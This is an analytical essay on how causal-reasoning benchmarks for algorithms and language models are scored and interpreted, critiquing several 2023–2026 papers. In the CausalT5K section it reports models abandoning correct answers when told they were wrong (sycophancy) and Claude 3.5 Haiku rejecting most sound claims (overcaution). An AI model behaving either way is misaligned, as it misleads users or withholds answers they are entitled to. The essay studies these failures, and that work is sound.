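Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, argues that every evaluation should include a negative control. Hers is a random graph with as many links as the algorithm reported. Comparing a new algorithm only with older ones can't show whether any of them works.

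For links without direction, one can calculate the chance level exactly. Suppose m pairs of variables could have a link, t of them do, and the guesser places g links at random. The expected scores are:

precision = t / m

recall = g / m

F1 = 2gt / (m(g + t))

If a model guesses links at random, its expected precision depends only on how dense the true graph is, and its expected recall only on how dense its guess is. It can therefore raise its expected F1 just by adding links. If direction also counts, a randomly chosen direction on a true link is right half the time, which halves the expected precision.

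Petersen's example has five variables, so ten possible links, of which eight are real. Random graphs with seven links have a median precision of 0.86 and a median recall of 0.75, which would look like good results in many papers. Linking every pair gives an F1 of 0.89.

A much lower score can be better evidence if chance is unlikely to produce it. In a study of depression and heart disease in 3,145 Danish men, two experts drew a graph with 30 links among 22 variables. A version of PC that uses the time order of the variables also reported 30 links, 10 of which matched the experts'. Precision and recall were both 0.33, but 30 randomly placed links would include about four matches on average, and the probability of ten or more would be 0.002.

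Comparing algorithms with random graphs also changes their ranking on the Sachs protein data. Petersen scored five algorithms against the 20-arrow answer key and drew 1,000 random graphs for each. LiNGAM relies on non-Gaussian noise, while BOSS and GES search for the graph with the best statistical score.

| Method | Links reported | Hamming distance | Average for random graphs with as many links | Random graphs at least as close |
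|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| NOTEARS | 16 | 22 | 27.1 | 5.0% |
| PC | 24 | 23 | 31.5 | 0.1% |
| GES | 30 | 30 | 34.2 | 11.4% |
| LiNGAM | 33 | 30 | 34.4 | 8.3% |
| BOSS | 32 | 35 | 35.2 | 51.0% |

The graph with no arrows beats all five algorithms on Hamming distance. The random-graph control shows that this score is no better than chance, because a random graph with no links is the same graph. NOTEARS comes closer to the key than PC, but PC is much further from chance because it reported eight more links. The empty graph's lead also depends on the set-up, since PC easily beat it when Reisach and his co-authors used the 17-arrow key.

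In simulations with ten variables and 400 observations, PC's precision on links was 0.90 when the true graph had 15 arrows and 0.85 when it had 30. Chance precision was 0.33 for the sparse graphs and 0.66 for the dense ones, so PC beat chance by much less on the dense graphs. On Hamming distance, random graphs did at least as well as PC in 0.2% of comparisons for the sparse graphs and 20% for the dense ones. Petersen concludes that none of the eight scores she tried separates PC from guessing on dense graphs. Her criterion is strict, since PC has to win at least 95% of the comparisons. On average, PC's graphs were still about four changes closer to the truth than random graphs.

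*Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) adopts the random-graph control and reports that its algorithm clearly beats the control at every density tested. Beating a random graph is a minimum requirement, because the graph ignores the data. Simple baselines that use the data, such as sorting by variance or the random-order regression in CausalArena, are harder to beat.

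Chance levels are useful even when the true graph is unknown. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* shuffles the variables' positions in a graph and checks whether the original contradicts the data less often than the shuffled versions do. Petersen warns that testing an algorithm's output this way requires fresh data, because most algorithms have already fitted the graph to the independences in the original data.

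Combining scores can hide how large each win was. CausalArena's overall ranking pools wins on F1 and on Hamming distance, and Li and colleagues count a narrow win the same as a wide one.

For yes-or-no questions, the equivalent of the empty graph is a constant answer, such as the "no" that gets about 85% on Corr2Cause.

### Rewarding guesses and rewarding doubt

Suppose the data fit both chains and the fork equally well, and a model is asked whether A causes C. A causes C in only one of the three graphs. If the test accepts only "yes" or "no" and scores answers against the graph that generated the data, a model that always answers "no" will be right two-thirds of the time when the graphs are equally common. A model that says the data don't settle the question gets no credit.

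A "cannot tell" option gives a model no reason to abstain unless wrong answers score lower than abstaining. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −k and abstaining 0. If a model is right with probability q, its expected score from answering is q − k(1 − q), so it should answer only if q is greater than k / (1 + k). With no penalty, any guess that might be right raises the expected score. The threshold rises to 50% with k = 1 and 75% with k = 3.

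The opposite problem arises when a test gives full marks for "cannot tell" and the evidence leaves most of its questions open. If "cannot tell" is the right answer to 80 questions out of 100, a model can score 80% by giving that answer every time. Builders therefore need to include claims that the evidence supports, refutes and leaves open, with a separate score for each type.

#### CausalT5K and its subset

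*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with 5,147 short cases in ten fields, from medicine to sport. Some describe sound evidence for a causal claim, such as a randomised trial or a lottery. Others contain one of ten traps, such as reverse causation or a sample of survivors only. In this benchmark, a model's Utility is the share of sound claims it accepts, and its Safety is the share of faulty claims it rejects.

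In the cases about interventions, a model gets credit for abstaining only if it gives a specific reason. In one case, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience. Instead of just answering "more research is needed", the model must point out the difference in experience, ask whether players of similar skill received the balls at random, and decline to endorse the claim that the ball improves scores until it knows.

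*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) uses a 454-case subset called CausalT3. Chang also worked on CausalT5K, and the two papers share most of their numbers, so they count as one body of evidence. The first two columns below come from 100 cases, half of them sound. The other columns come from 304 cases in which the researchers told the model that it was probably wrong and should think again, whether or not it had been right.

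| Model | Sound claims accepted | Faulty claims rejected | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 37.9% | 33.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% | 87.8% | 12.7% | 64.9% | 84.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% | 61.8% | 20.7% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 60% | 100% | 96.7% | 75.2% | 100% | 27.3% |
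| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 96% | 81.6% | 75.8% | 5.4% | 20.7% |

The model's identity is uncertain in one row because Chang attributes the figures to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Geng and colleagues attribute the same figures to Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026.

Haiku rejected nearly every faulty claim, but also 60% of the sound ones. In one case it denied that striking a match had caused the match to light, because oxygen and the absence of wind were also necessary. With only 50 sound claims, its 40% acceptance rate on them could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%, still far below GPT-4 Turbo's.

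A test in which every claim should be rejected would hide this fault, because a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Another set of 1,360 cases was built this way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on it, accepting only 1.5% of the claims.

Three different models lead the columns on pressure. GPT-4 Turbo's first answers were the most accurate, GPT-5.2 abandoned the fewest right answers, and GPT-3.5, whose first answers were the least accurate, had the most accurate final answers. A model that changed its answers regardless of whether they were right would abandon right answers at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo comes close to that, though it had only about six wrong answers to correct. Haiku did worse, abandoning three-quarters of its right answers while correcting about 3 of 56 wrong ones. A bare expression of doubt had more effect here than argument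 did in Chang's study, which found that most models hardly changed their position when the user argued for a faulty claim.

#### How "cannot tell" enters the score

The counterfactual cases allow a third answer, "conditional", for questions that the story leaves open. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time, and its Safety was 20%, compared with 75% for GPT-4 Turbo. Chang attributes the gap to paralysis, but also lists GPT-5.2 as a model that accepts invalid claims. Safety doesn't distinguish between these two failures, because abstaining on an invalid claim gets the same mark as endorsing it.

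The reported errors don't resolve this either. GPT-5.2 was reportedly right in 59.5% of cases and wrongly answered "conditional" in 15%. If it answered "conditional" in 92% of the same cases, that answer would have been right in 77% of them, which is more than the 59.5% it got right overall. The 92% figure and the error rates probably come from different samples, since Chang reports 100 counterfactual cases and Geng and colleagues list 200.

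The amount of caution required by the answer key also varies. In one case, Bob presses a button and a machine beeps, and the question is whether it would have beeped if he hadn't pressed it. The correct answer in the key is no, and GPT-5.2 was marked wrong for mentioning possible timers. Another case claims that printing money to cover deficits caused Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s. The correct answer in the key is to reject the claim because the story includes no comparison with other policies, and all six models tested were marked wrong. Of the 42 cases that at least four of the six models got wrong, 33 were about history. In some of those, the models and the annotators may have applied different standards of proof.

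Models can also identify a problem without accounting for it in their answer. In a further 1,000 cases, five models pointed out the flaw 77% to 91% of the time, but in roughly half of all cases they pointed it out and then ignored it in their answer. GPT-4o, for example, agreed that national wealth drives both chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes, then concluded that the evidence weakly supported an effect of chocolate. A scorer who gave credit for mentioning the hidden common cause would have missed this error.

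To reduce both kinds of error, Chang adds a second model that checks whether each answer follows from the reasoning given for it and sends the answer back if it doesn't. This reportedly made GPT-5.2 answer "conditional" less often. The retry prompt also includes instructions to be sceptical and ignore the user's hints, and Chang did not test the parts separately, so it is unclear whether the checking or the instructions helped. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) studies the opposite risk, that models asked to support decisions stop withholding judgement when the evidence is insufficient.

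### What a results table should state

- Whether the score counts direction, and whether a reversed arrow costs one error or two.
- Whether the key is one graph or an equivalence class, and how many pairs an intervention distance covers.
- How many arrows the true graphs contain and how many each method reported.
- What an empty graph, a random graph with as many arrows and each constant answer would score.
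- How much results vary between runs, and how many cases each figure rests on.
- Separate results for supported, refuted and unsettled claims, with the marks given for "cannot tell" and for missing answers.
- The exact model version, the prompt and the date of the test.

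## What a high score would show about reasoning

A benchmark score measures how often a system gave the expected answer. People usually want to conclude more from it, such as that the system can reason about causes, or that scientists could trust it with data nobody has analysed. These conclusions vary in strength, and each needs evidence beyond the score.

### Five claims a score might support

| Claim about the system | A suitable test | Evidence needed besides accuracy |
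|---|---|---|
| It applies stated graph rules | Give it a graph and ask which variables are independent | It succeeds on larger graphs and new names, and its answer changes when the graph does |
| It infers structure from samples | Give it raw data from a known system | It beats sorting by variance or R², and still does so on data from a different simulator |
| It knows when the data do not suffice | Mix claims that the data support, refute and leave open | It does well on each type separately, and changes its answer when decisive data arrive |
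| It chooses informative interventions | Let it run a limited number of experiments | It needs fewer experiments than random choice, and adapts them to earlier results |
| It does all this unprompted in unfamiliar settings | Set a practical task that never mentions causes | It succeeds without an outline of the method, and predicts the effects of new interventions |

The first three claims are true of the PC algorithm when it has perfect data that meet its assumptions, but it can't choose an experiment or recognise that a manager's question about advertising is causal. A language model that matched PC would be useful, though its score would support only those three claims.

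The garden example is a simple test of the third claim. A model given only the correlations among rain, wet grass and wet shoes should answer that the data don't settle whether rain causes wet shoes. Once it is also given the sprinkler data, it should answer "yes". A model that relies on common knowledge will answer "yes" both times, and one that has learned only to be cautious will abstain both times, so only a model that uses the data gets both questions right.

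The fifth claim is the hardest to support because prompts often supply part of the method. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3.5-27B lost about 50 points when researchers removed the instructions for building a graph. Its high score with the instructions is good evidence for the first claim but very weak evidence for the fifth.

### The "causal parrots" argument

*Causal Parrots* explains how a language model could repeat causal facts without inferring any. Observations alone are almost never enough to answer questions about interventions. But many sentences in the training text report what experiments and physical theory have already established, so a model can learn the answers as correlations between words.

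The paper formalises this with a "meta" structural causal model, whose observations contain the answers to questions about interventions in another model. In its example, a country has high chocolate consumption only if it is rich and a coin lands heads, and many Nobel prizes only if it is rich and a second coin lands heads. If half of all countries are rich, a quarter have many prizes, and forcing everyone to eat chocolate would not change that share. A reader who has seen the causal graph in print can say that the share would stay the same without having any data on chocolate or prizes.

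The paper conjectures that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is because the fact was in its training data and repeating it minimised the training error. Proving this would require identifying where the facts came from, showing that they were the best answers by the training objective, and showing that models give those answers. The paper calls the first two steps "arguably infeasible" and tests only the third. But a model that reasons would also give correct answers, so that test can't distinguish reasoning from recitation.

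Some of the paper's results fit the conjecture poorly. One set of questions describes chains of made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and asks whether one causes another. GPT-4 got all six right without worked examples, while GPT-3 got none right without examples and three with them. Training text is unlikely to have included the fact that a Quab causes a Wahrg. Six questions are very few, but a model that answers them by applying "if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C" is using a general rule on a new case.

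#### Does the origin of a procedure matter?

*Causal Parrots* replies that worked examples supply the reasoning, so a model may be copying the steps without understanding them. This caution is justified, because two of the older models began giving the same answer to every question after seeing examples, and always answering "yes" scores 75% on one of the paper's tests.

A valid procedure produces valid conclusions whoever invented it. Statisticians learn causal inference from textbooks, and the PC algorithm follows rules its inventors wrote. *Causal Parrots* grants that a model can count as causal with respect to a question if it has the right fact about the intervention, wherever that fact came from. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adds that experimental results remain experimental evidence for someone who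 only reads about them. Training text contains many such results, along with explanations and accounts of people debugging programs.

This is a good answer to the claim that nothing learned from text can be inference, but it doesn't show that a particular model follows a procedure, which has to be tested. The fine-tuned RoBERTa that lost 27 points on Corr2Cause when researchers renamed the variables was probably relying on something other than such a procedure. Qwen3.5-27B usually changed its answer when researchers replaced the graph it had written, so it was evidently using the graph. Whether a model is a parrot may therefore depend on the model and the task.

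### Should language models decide causal direction?

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes barring language models from determining whether one variable causes another or in which direction, and barring algorithms from using the models' answers to these questions as prior knowledge. A model could still help an algorithm search, for example by suggesting which graph to try next, but the algorithm would have to choose the final graph using a statistical score computed from the data.

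Their theoretical argument compares two ways of factoring a probability. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

A causal graph needs only the direct causes of each variable:

P(X₁, …, X_n) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(X_n | causes of X_n)

Suppose a text reports that rain made the ground wet, which made people walk carefully. Once we know that the ground is wet, knowing that it rained doesn't help us predict how people walk, but a language model still takes the word "rain" into account. Wu and colleagues conclude that such a model has no theoretical basis for identifying causes.

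That doesn't follow, because the first formula is true of any text, including the printed output of the PC algorithm. A model that receives the word "rain" can also learn to give it no weight. The first formula is about words and the second is about events, so a model could describe a causal graph correctly whatever order it put the words in.

Their experiments are more persuasive. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on texts that stated causal relationships. The models did better when the text used explicit causal words such as "because", and some did much worse when it mentioned the effect before the cause. Yamin and colleagues found the same weakness in stories. Both studies used models that are now about two years old, so they don't justify a permanent ban.

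#### Opinions as prior knowledge

Many hybrid methods add a score for agreement with the language model to a score for fit with the data. Bayes' rule supports this if both scores are logarithms of probabilities. The language model score then acts as a prior, which should matter less as the data accumulate. Wu and colleagues object that the two scores are on different scales, and their objection applies to methods that turn a model's answers into arbitrary bonus points instead of probabilities.

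Standard scores such as BIC, which rewards fit and penalises complexity, give the same value to every graph in an equivalence class, so even a slight preference from the language model would decide between a chain and a fork. The data can't correct the model's mistakes there.

The same problem affects the method they recommend. When several graphs tie for the best score, the search returns only one of them, and the language model's suggestions influence which one. Before the search begins, the model also discards pairs of variables that it rates very unlikely to be causally related. This decides whether an arrow exists, which their own rule forbids. It would be cleaner to return the equivalence class and report the directions the model suggests separately, as an opinion.

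Wu and colleagues also suspect that some published successes come from the prompts. They tested GPT-4 on 14 small standard datasets, using either hand-refined prompts with accurate causal statements or rougher text from sources such as Wikipedia. With the rougher text, most of GPT-4's mistaken priors remained after the algorithm combined them with data. The refined prompts led to fewer errors, but only because people had already improved the information in them. A high score on such a test could therefore reflect the prompt writer's knowledge of the correct answers.

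### A claimed proof that training cannot work

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, published by Amartya Roy and Sonali Parbhoo in May 2026, presents a "kernel obstruction theorem." The theorem is intended to show that neither fine-tuning nor prompting with examples can make a language model reliably distinguish causal graphs that produce nearly identical observations.

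The theorem is about kernel predictors, which judge new cases by their similarity to earlier ones. Such a predictor converts each question and answer into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and computes a weighted sum of them as the score. If s⁺ is the score of the right answer and s⁻ the score of a wrong one, then

|s⁺ − s⁻| ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

B is the maximum length of the weight vector, κ is the maximum length of a feature vector, and δ measures how far the two feature vectors are from pointing in the same direction. If B and κ are both 1, the gap is at most 0.2 when δ is 0.02 and at most 0.02 when δ is 0.0002.

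Roy and Parbhoo estimate that δ shrinks in proportion to 1/d² for graphs with d variables. They reason that a larger graph takes much longer to describe, but the right and wrong answers still differ by only a few words. The largest possible gap then shrinks in proportion to 1/d, unless the weights grow without limit.

#### What the bound assumes

The theorem assumes "lazy" training, in which a model's weights change so little that its feature vectors stay practically fixed. It also assumes a fixed limit on B. Whether either assumption holds for the training of today's language models is an empirical question.

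The proof needs an assumption that the theorem doesn't state. For feature vectors of lengths a and b, the squared distance is at most (a − b)² + 2δab, but the proof drops the first term. Suppose one vector has length 1 and the other points in the same direction with length 0.5. Then δ is 0, so the theorem's bound on the difference in scores is 0, yet with B = 1 the scores can differ by 0.5. The bound is correct if the vectors have equal lengths.

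Even the corrected bound only limits the gap between the two scores. It doesn't imply wrong answers, because a model that picks the higher-scoring answer is right whenever s⁺ is larger than s⁻, however slightly. The argument would also apply to tasks that don't involve causes. Adding "favourable" or "unfavourable" to the end of a long film review also gives two nearly identical texts, so by the same reasoning a trained model couldn't confidently tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones.

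The theorem fits models that reason at length especially badly. Its scores include the written reasoning, but the estimate of δ assumes that the right and wrong reasoning are identical until the last step. A model that identifies a collider will write something different from one that misses it, often long before the conclusion. Training a model to reason may also change its feature vectors, and Roy and Parbhoo mention leaving the lazy regime as a possible way to avoid the ceiling. Prompts that set out the PC algorithm have produced scores above 80 on Corr2Cause, although their paper lists such prompts among the methods limited by the ceiling.

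#### The chain and the fork

The paper's main example is a chain and a fork with identical descriptions that supposedly "require opposite labels". This can't happen in Corr2Cause, because Jin and colleagues wrote one set of questions and answers for both graphs. The paper also wrongly states that the two graphs are not equivalent.

A chain and a collider in a large graph would be a real near miss, where a few independence statements distinguish them. The theorem doesn't directly address that case either, because it compares two answers to one question rather than answers to two similar questions.

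#### Asking the model about interventions

In Roy and Parbhoo's remedy, Agentic Causal Bayesian Optimization (A-CBO), an outside program chooses the graph instead of the language model. The model first proposes up to eight graphs that might fit the description. The program then picks a question on which the graphs disagree, such as "does C change if someone sets A?", sends it to the model, and raises the probability of the graphs that match the model's answer. It repeats this for up to 20 rounds.

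No one performs these interventions. The model is given only the original description, which for a chain or fork doesn't determine whether setting A changes C. The program treats the model's answer as an experimental result, but the answer can't add any evidence. If the program selects the chain, it will also accept "A directly causes B", which the answer key marks as wrong because the fork remains possible.

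The convergence guarantee is faulty too. For eight graphs and a model that answers 99% of questions correctly, the formula gives at least a 92% chance of finding the right graph after one round. But a single yes-or-no answer can lead the program to only two choices, so if the eight graphs are equally likely, the program can be right at most 25% of the time. The proof fails because one question rarely separates the true graph from all the others at once.

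The reported gains on Corr2Cause are large. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 34.2 when asked directly and 93.2 with A-CBO. The paper attributes the whole gain to A-CBO's loop of questions about interventions, but A-CBO also has the model write down graphs and uses a program to check the claim against them. Without a control that keeps those steps and omits the questions, the cause of the gain is unknown. The paper also gives the size of the test set as 7,524 questions, but Corr2Cause has 1,162 test questions, and 7,524 is the number of five-variable questions in its training set.

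#### A test whose answers are all "no"

Extended Corr2Cause, introduced in the same paper, has 18,000 test questions about graphs with 7 to 24 variables. According to the paper, the correct answer to every question is "no", so a program that always answers "no" would score 100%.

| Method | Accuracy on Extended Corr2Cause |
|---|---|
| Always answer "no" | 100% |
| A-CBO with GLM-5.1 | 83% or 86% (the paper gives both) |
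| RoBERTa-Large trained on preferred and rejected answers | 58% |
| RoBERTa-Large with ordinary fine-tuning | 52% |

The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 70% on the smallest graphs to 35% on the largest, which Roy and Parbhoo take as confirmation of their theorem. A simpler explanation may be that the model learned from its training data how often the answer is "yes" at each graph size. In the full dataset, that proportion rises from 16% with 7 variables to 46% with 18 or more. If every correct answer is "no", a model that guessed only from those proportions would score about 84% on the smallest graphs and 54% on the largest.

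The paper also reports F1 scores above 80 on this test. If no correct answer is "yes", the usual F1 can't exceed 0, so the paper either calculates it differently or describes the labels incorrectly. Either way, the test doesn't show that a system can recognise a valid causal conclusion in a large graph.

### Does learning transfer?

A model that has learned a rule should be able to use it on problems unlike those in its training. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a small model of 67 million parameters, trained from scratch so that it couldn't have read about causes elsewhere. Each training example described the arrows of a causal graph in words, asked a question and gave the answer. One set of questions asked whether one variable causes another through intermediate steps, and another asked about d-separation.

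The training graphs were chains of three to six variables. When all the arrows pointed forward, the model learned to handle longer chains but failed on graphs with branches. When the researchers reversed some arrows at random, which created forks and colliders, the resulting model also handled branches, chains of up to 15 variables and much longer names. It beat GPT-4 on d-separation. Testing only on longer chains would have suggested that the first model had learned the general rule.

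The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on these examples and tested it on benchmarks it had not trained on. On CLEAR, a benchmark of questions about causal graphs, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about d-separation rose from 30% to 70%. The starting score was below chance, so part of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format. On Corr2Cause, its F1 doubled to about 37, eight points above GPT-4's score from 2023 but only about ten above the score for always answering "yes". The rules apparently transferred much better to questions that state the graph than to questions that require the model to infer it.

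#### Training on simulators

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) generates richer training problems by having a language model write structural causal models as computer programs, adding one variable at a time and checking that the program still runs. Running the program gives the correct answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual. The variables have meaningless four-letter names. The trained model must predict all the variables instead of just one, which makes lucky guesses less likely.

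Astorga and colleagues report that this training also improved answers about medical systems and systems described in ordinary language, as well as results on benchmarks built by others. The models did better when the simulators grew gradually more complex, and they outperformed larger models of the same family without this training. Because the training problems used nonsense names, learning medical facts can't explain the improvement on medical questions.

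But every problem gives the model a full description of the system, so it learns to work out consequences from known mechanisms. This supports a demanding form of the first claim. Discovering mechanisms from data is a different task, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

#### Learning to experiment by watching

Lampinen and colleagues come closer to the fourth claim. They trained an agent to imitate an expert that first changed each of five variables, A to E, and then used what it had learned to maximize one of them. The causal graph was different in every episode, but D never affected E during training. In the test, D either was the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from that influence to E.

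In the test, the agent performed its own interventions and earned nearly the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched correlation-based strategies or simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. It had therefore learned a way of finding effects, including one that never occurred in its training. Further experiments confirmed that it needed to intervene at test time, not just observe.

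This is weaker evidence about *choosing* experiments, because the expert tried every variable in a fixed order. In a harder version with ten variables, the agent tested only the five relevant ones, even in combinations it had never seen, but it was given a cue that identified them. To satisfy the fourth claim, an agent would have to work out which variables were relevant itself.

They also tried a language model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, on a text game. The model had to experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked games in which only two of these properties ever mattered, and in the test game the third did. Chinchilla generalised to the third property only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had chosen examples that worked well on the first two properties. The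 result shows that a model trained only to predict text can apply an experimental strategy to a new case, though in 2023 it needed a lot of help to do so.

### Do causal scores measure a separate ability?

If a causal benchmark measured only general ability, it would rank models in close to the same order as other benchmarks do. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 language models on a game in which agents design drones and try to discover why some survive, then calculated rank correlations with benchmarks of coding, reasoning, long tasks and other skills. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

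All of these correlations were below 0.35 except the one with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Scores on the game's multi-turn and single-turn versions correlated at 0.65. Chen and colleagues conclude that the game consistently measures something that existing benchmarks mostly miss.

With 30 models, an observed correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.6. Random variation in the scores also weakens correlations. If the game's reliability is 0.65, the correlation without noise in the game scores would be about 0.43. That is still far from 1, so general ability probably doesn't explain most of the ranking.

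The missing factor isn't necessarily causal reasoning. The correlations use the drones' survival rate, and Chen and colleagues found that agents can achieve high survival without understanding why their design works. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the agents' written reports. Both versions might equally be measuring skill at this particular game, such as a willingness to try extreme designs.

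The reports provide one piece of evidence that understanding matters. Among agents whose drones survived 75–85% of the time during exploration, those that met all three criteria for causal reasoning did 3.0 points better in the final test than in exploration, while the others did 4.5 points worse. None of the other qualities the judges scored, such as the use of data, made a clear difference. Few agents met all three criteria, but the result is what we would expect if a correct causal explanation keeps an agent from reading too much into a small sample.

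### When success requires a causal model

A theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, links an agent's performance to its causal knowledge. The agent makes a decision in an environment that others can intervene on. Its regret is the difference between the expected result of the best decision and that of its own. If the agent has low regret under a large enough set of interventions, its decisions contain an approximate causal model of the environment. If its regret is zero, the model is exact.

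The proof recovers the model from the points where the agent changes its bet. Suppose an agent bets on whether the grass is wet, without seeing it, and wins one point if it is right. We tell it that with probability p someone has turned on the sprinkler, and that otherwise someone has covered the grass to keep it dry. If the sprinkler wets the grass 80% of the time, the grass is wet with probability 0.8p, so the best bet changes from "dry" to "wet" when p passes 0.625. An observer who sees the switch at 0.625 can calculate 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. The agent must somehow have had that figure, even if nobody ever asked it about sprinklers.

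Repeating this with the sprinkler off shows how much the sprinkler matters, and other combinations of interventions reveal the rest of the graph. The theorem covers every variable that affects the agent's reward, including those the agent can't observe. When regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow roughly in proportion to the regret, and the recovered graph may miss weak arrows. A converse theorem shows that a good causal model is also enough to find low-regret decisions.

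The conditions are demanding. The agent has to do well under interventions on all the variables in the environment, and under random mixtures of those interventions. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect this condition could be relaxed. They exclude a few finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable affects how much the reward varies but not its average.

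#### What the theorem does not say about test scores

An ordinary benchmark score is an average over one fixed set of questions, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. A model can do well by using any pattern the questions happen to share, as the fine-tuned models on Corr2Cause did. Adding a few altered versions of the questions makes this harder, but still covers far fewer than all possible interventions.

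A low score doesn't show that an agent lacks a causal model either. The theorem concerns the information contained in an agent's decisions, which the agent may not be able to put into words. An experienced gardener might choose well however the weather changes and still fail a written test on d-separation.

The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce a causal model. If the training data don't identify the causal structure, no agent can reliably learn it from them, so none can be robust in the sense the theorem requires. Richens and Everitt point out that a simple prediction task can contain a hidden causal discovery problem. For example, a program that predicts a disease from its symptoms must represent the direction of causation correctly to cope with changes to either, but records of the two together may not be enough to determine that direction.

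*General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent that considers only the immediate outcome of an action can be optimal without learning the probabilities with which its actions change the world. A high score on a benchmark that rewards only the next step may therefore not show whether the agent has a model of what happens later.

Benchmark builders could use the proof's method more directly than its conclusion, by asking a system for decisions under many combinations of interventions, finding where its choices change, and calculating which causal graph those choices imply. Richens and Everitt did this in simulation with 1,000 random environments, each containing two hidden variables, and measured how errors in the recovered graph depended on the agent's regret. Benchmark builders could also compare the graph implied by a language model's decisions with the graph it draws when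 asked. If the two differed, the model's written explanation would be a poor guide to how it would act.
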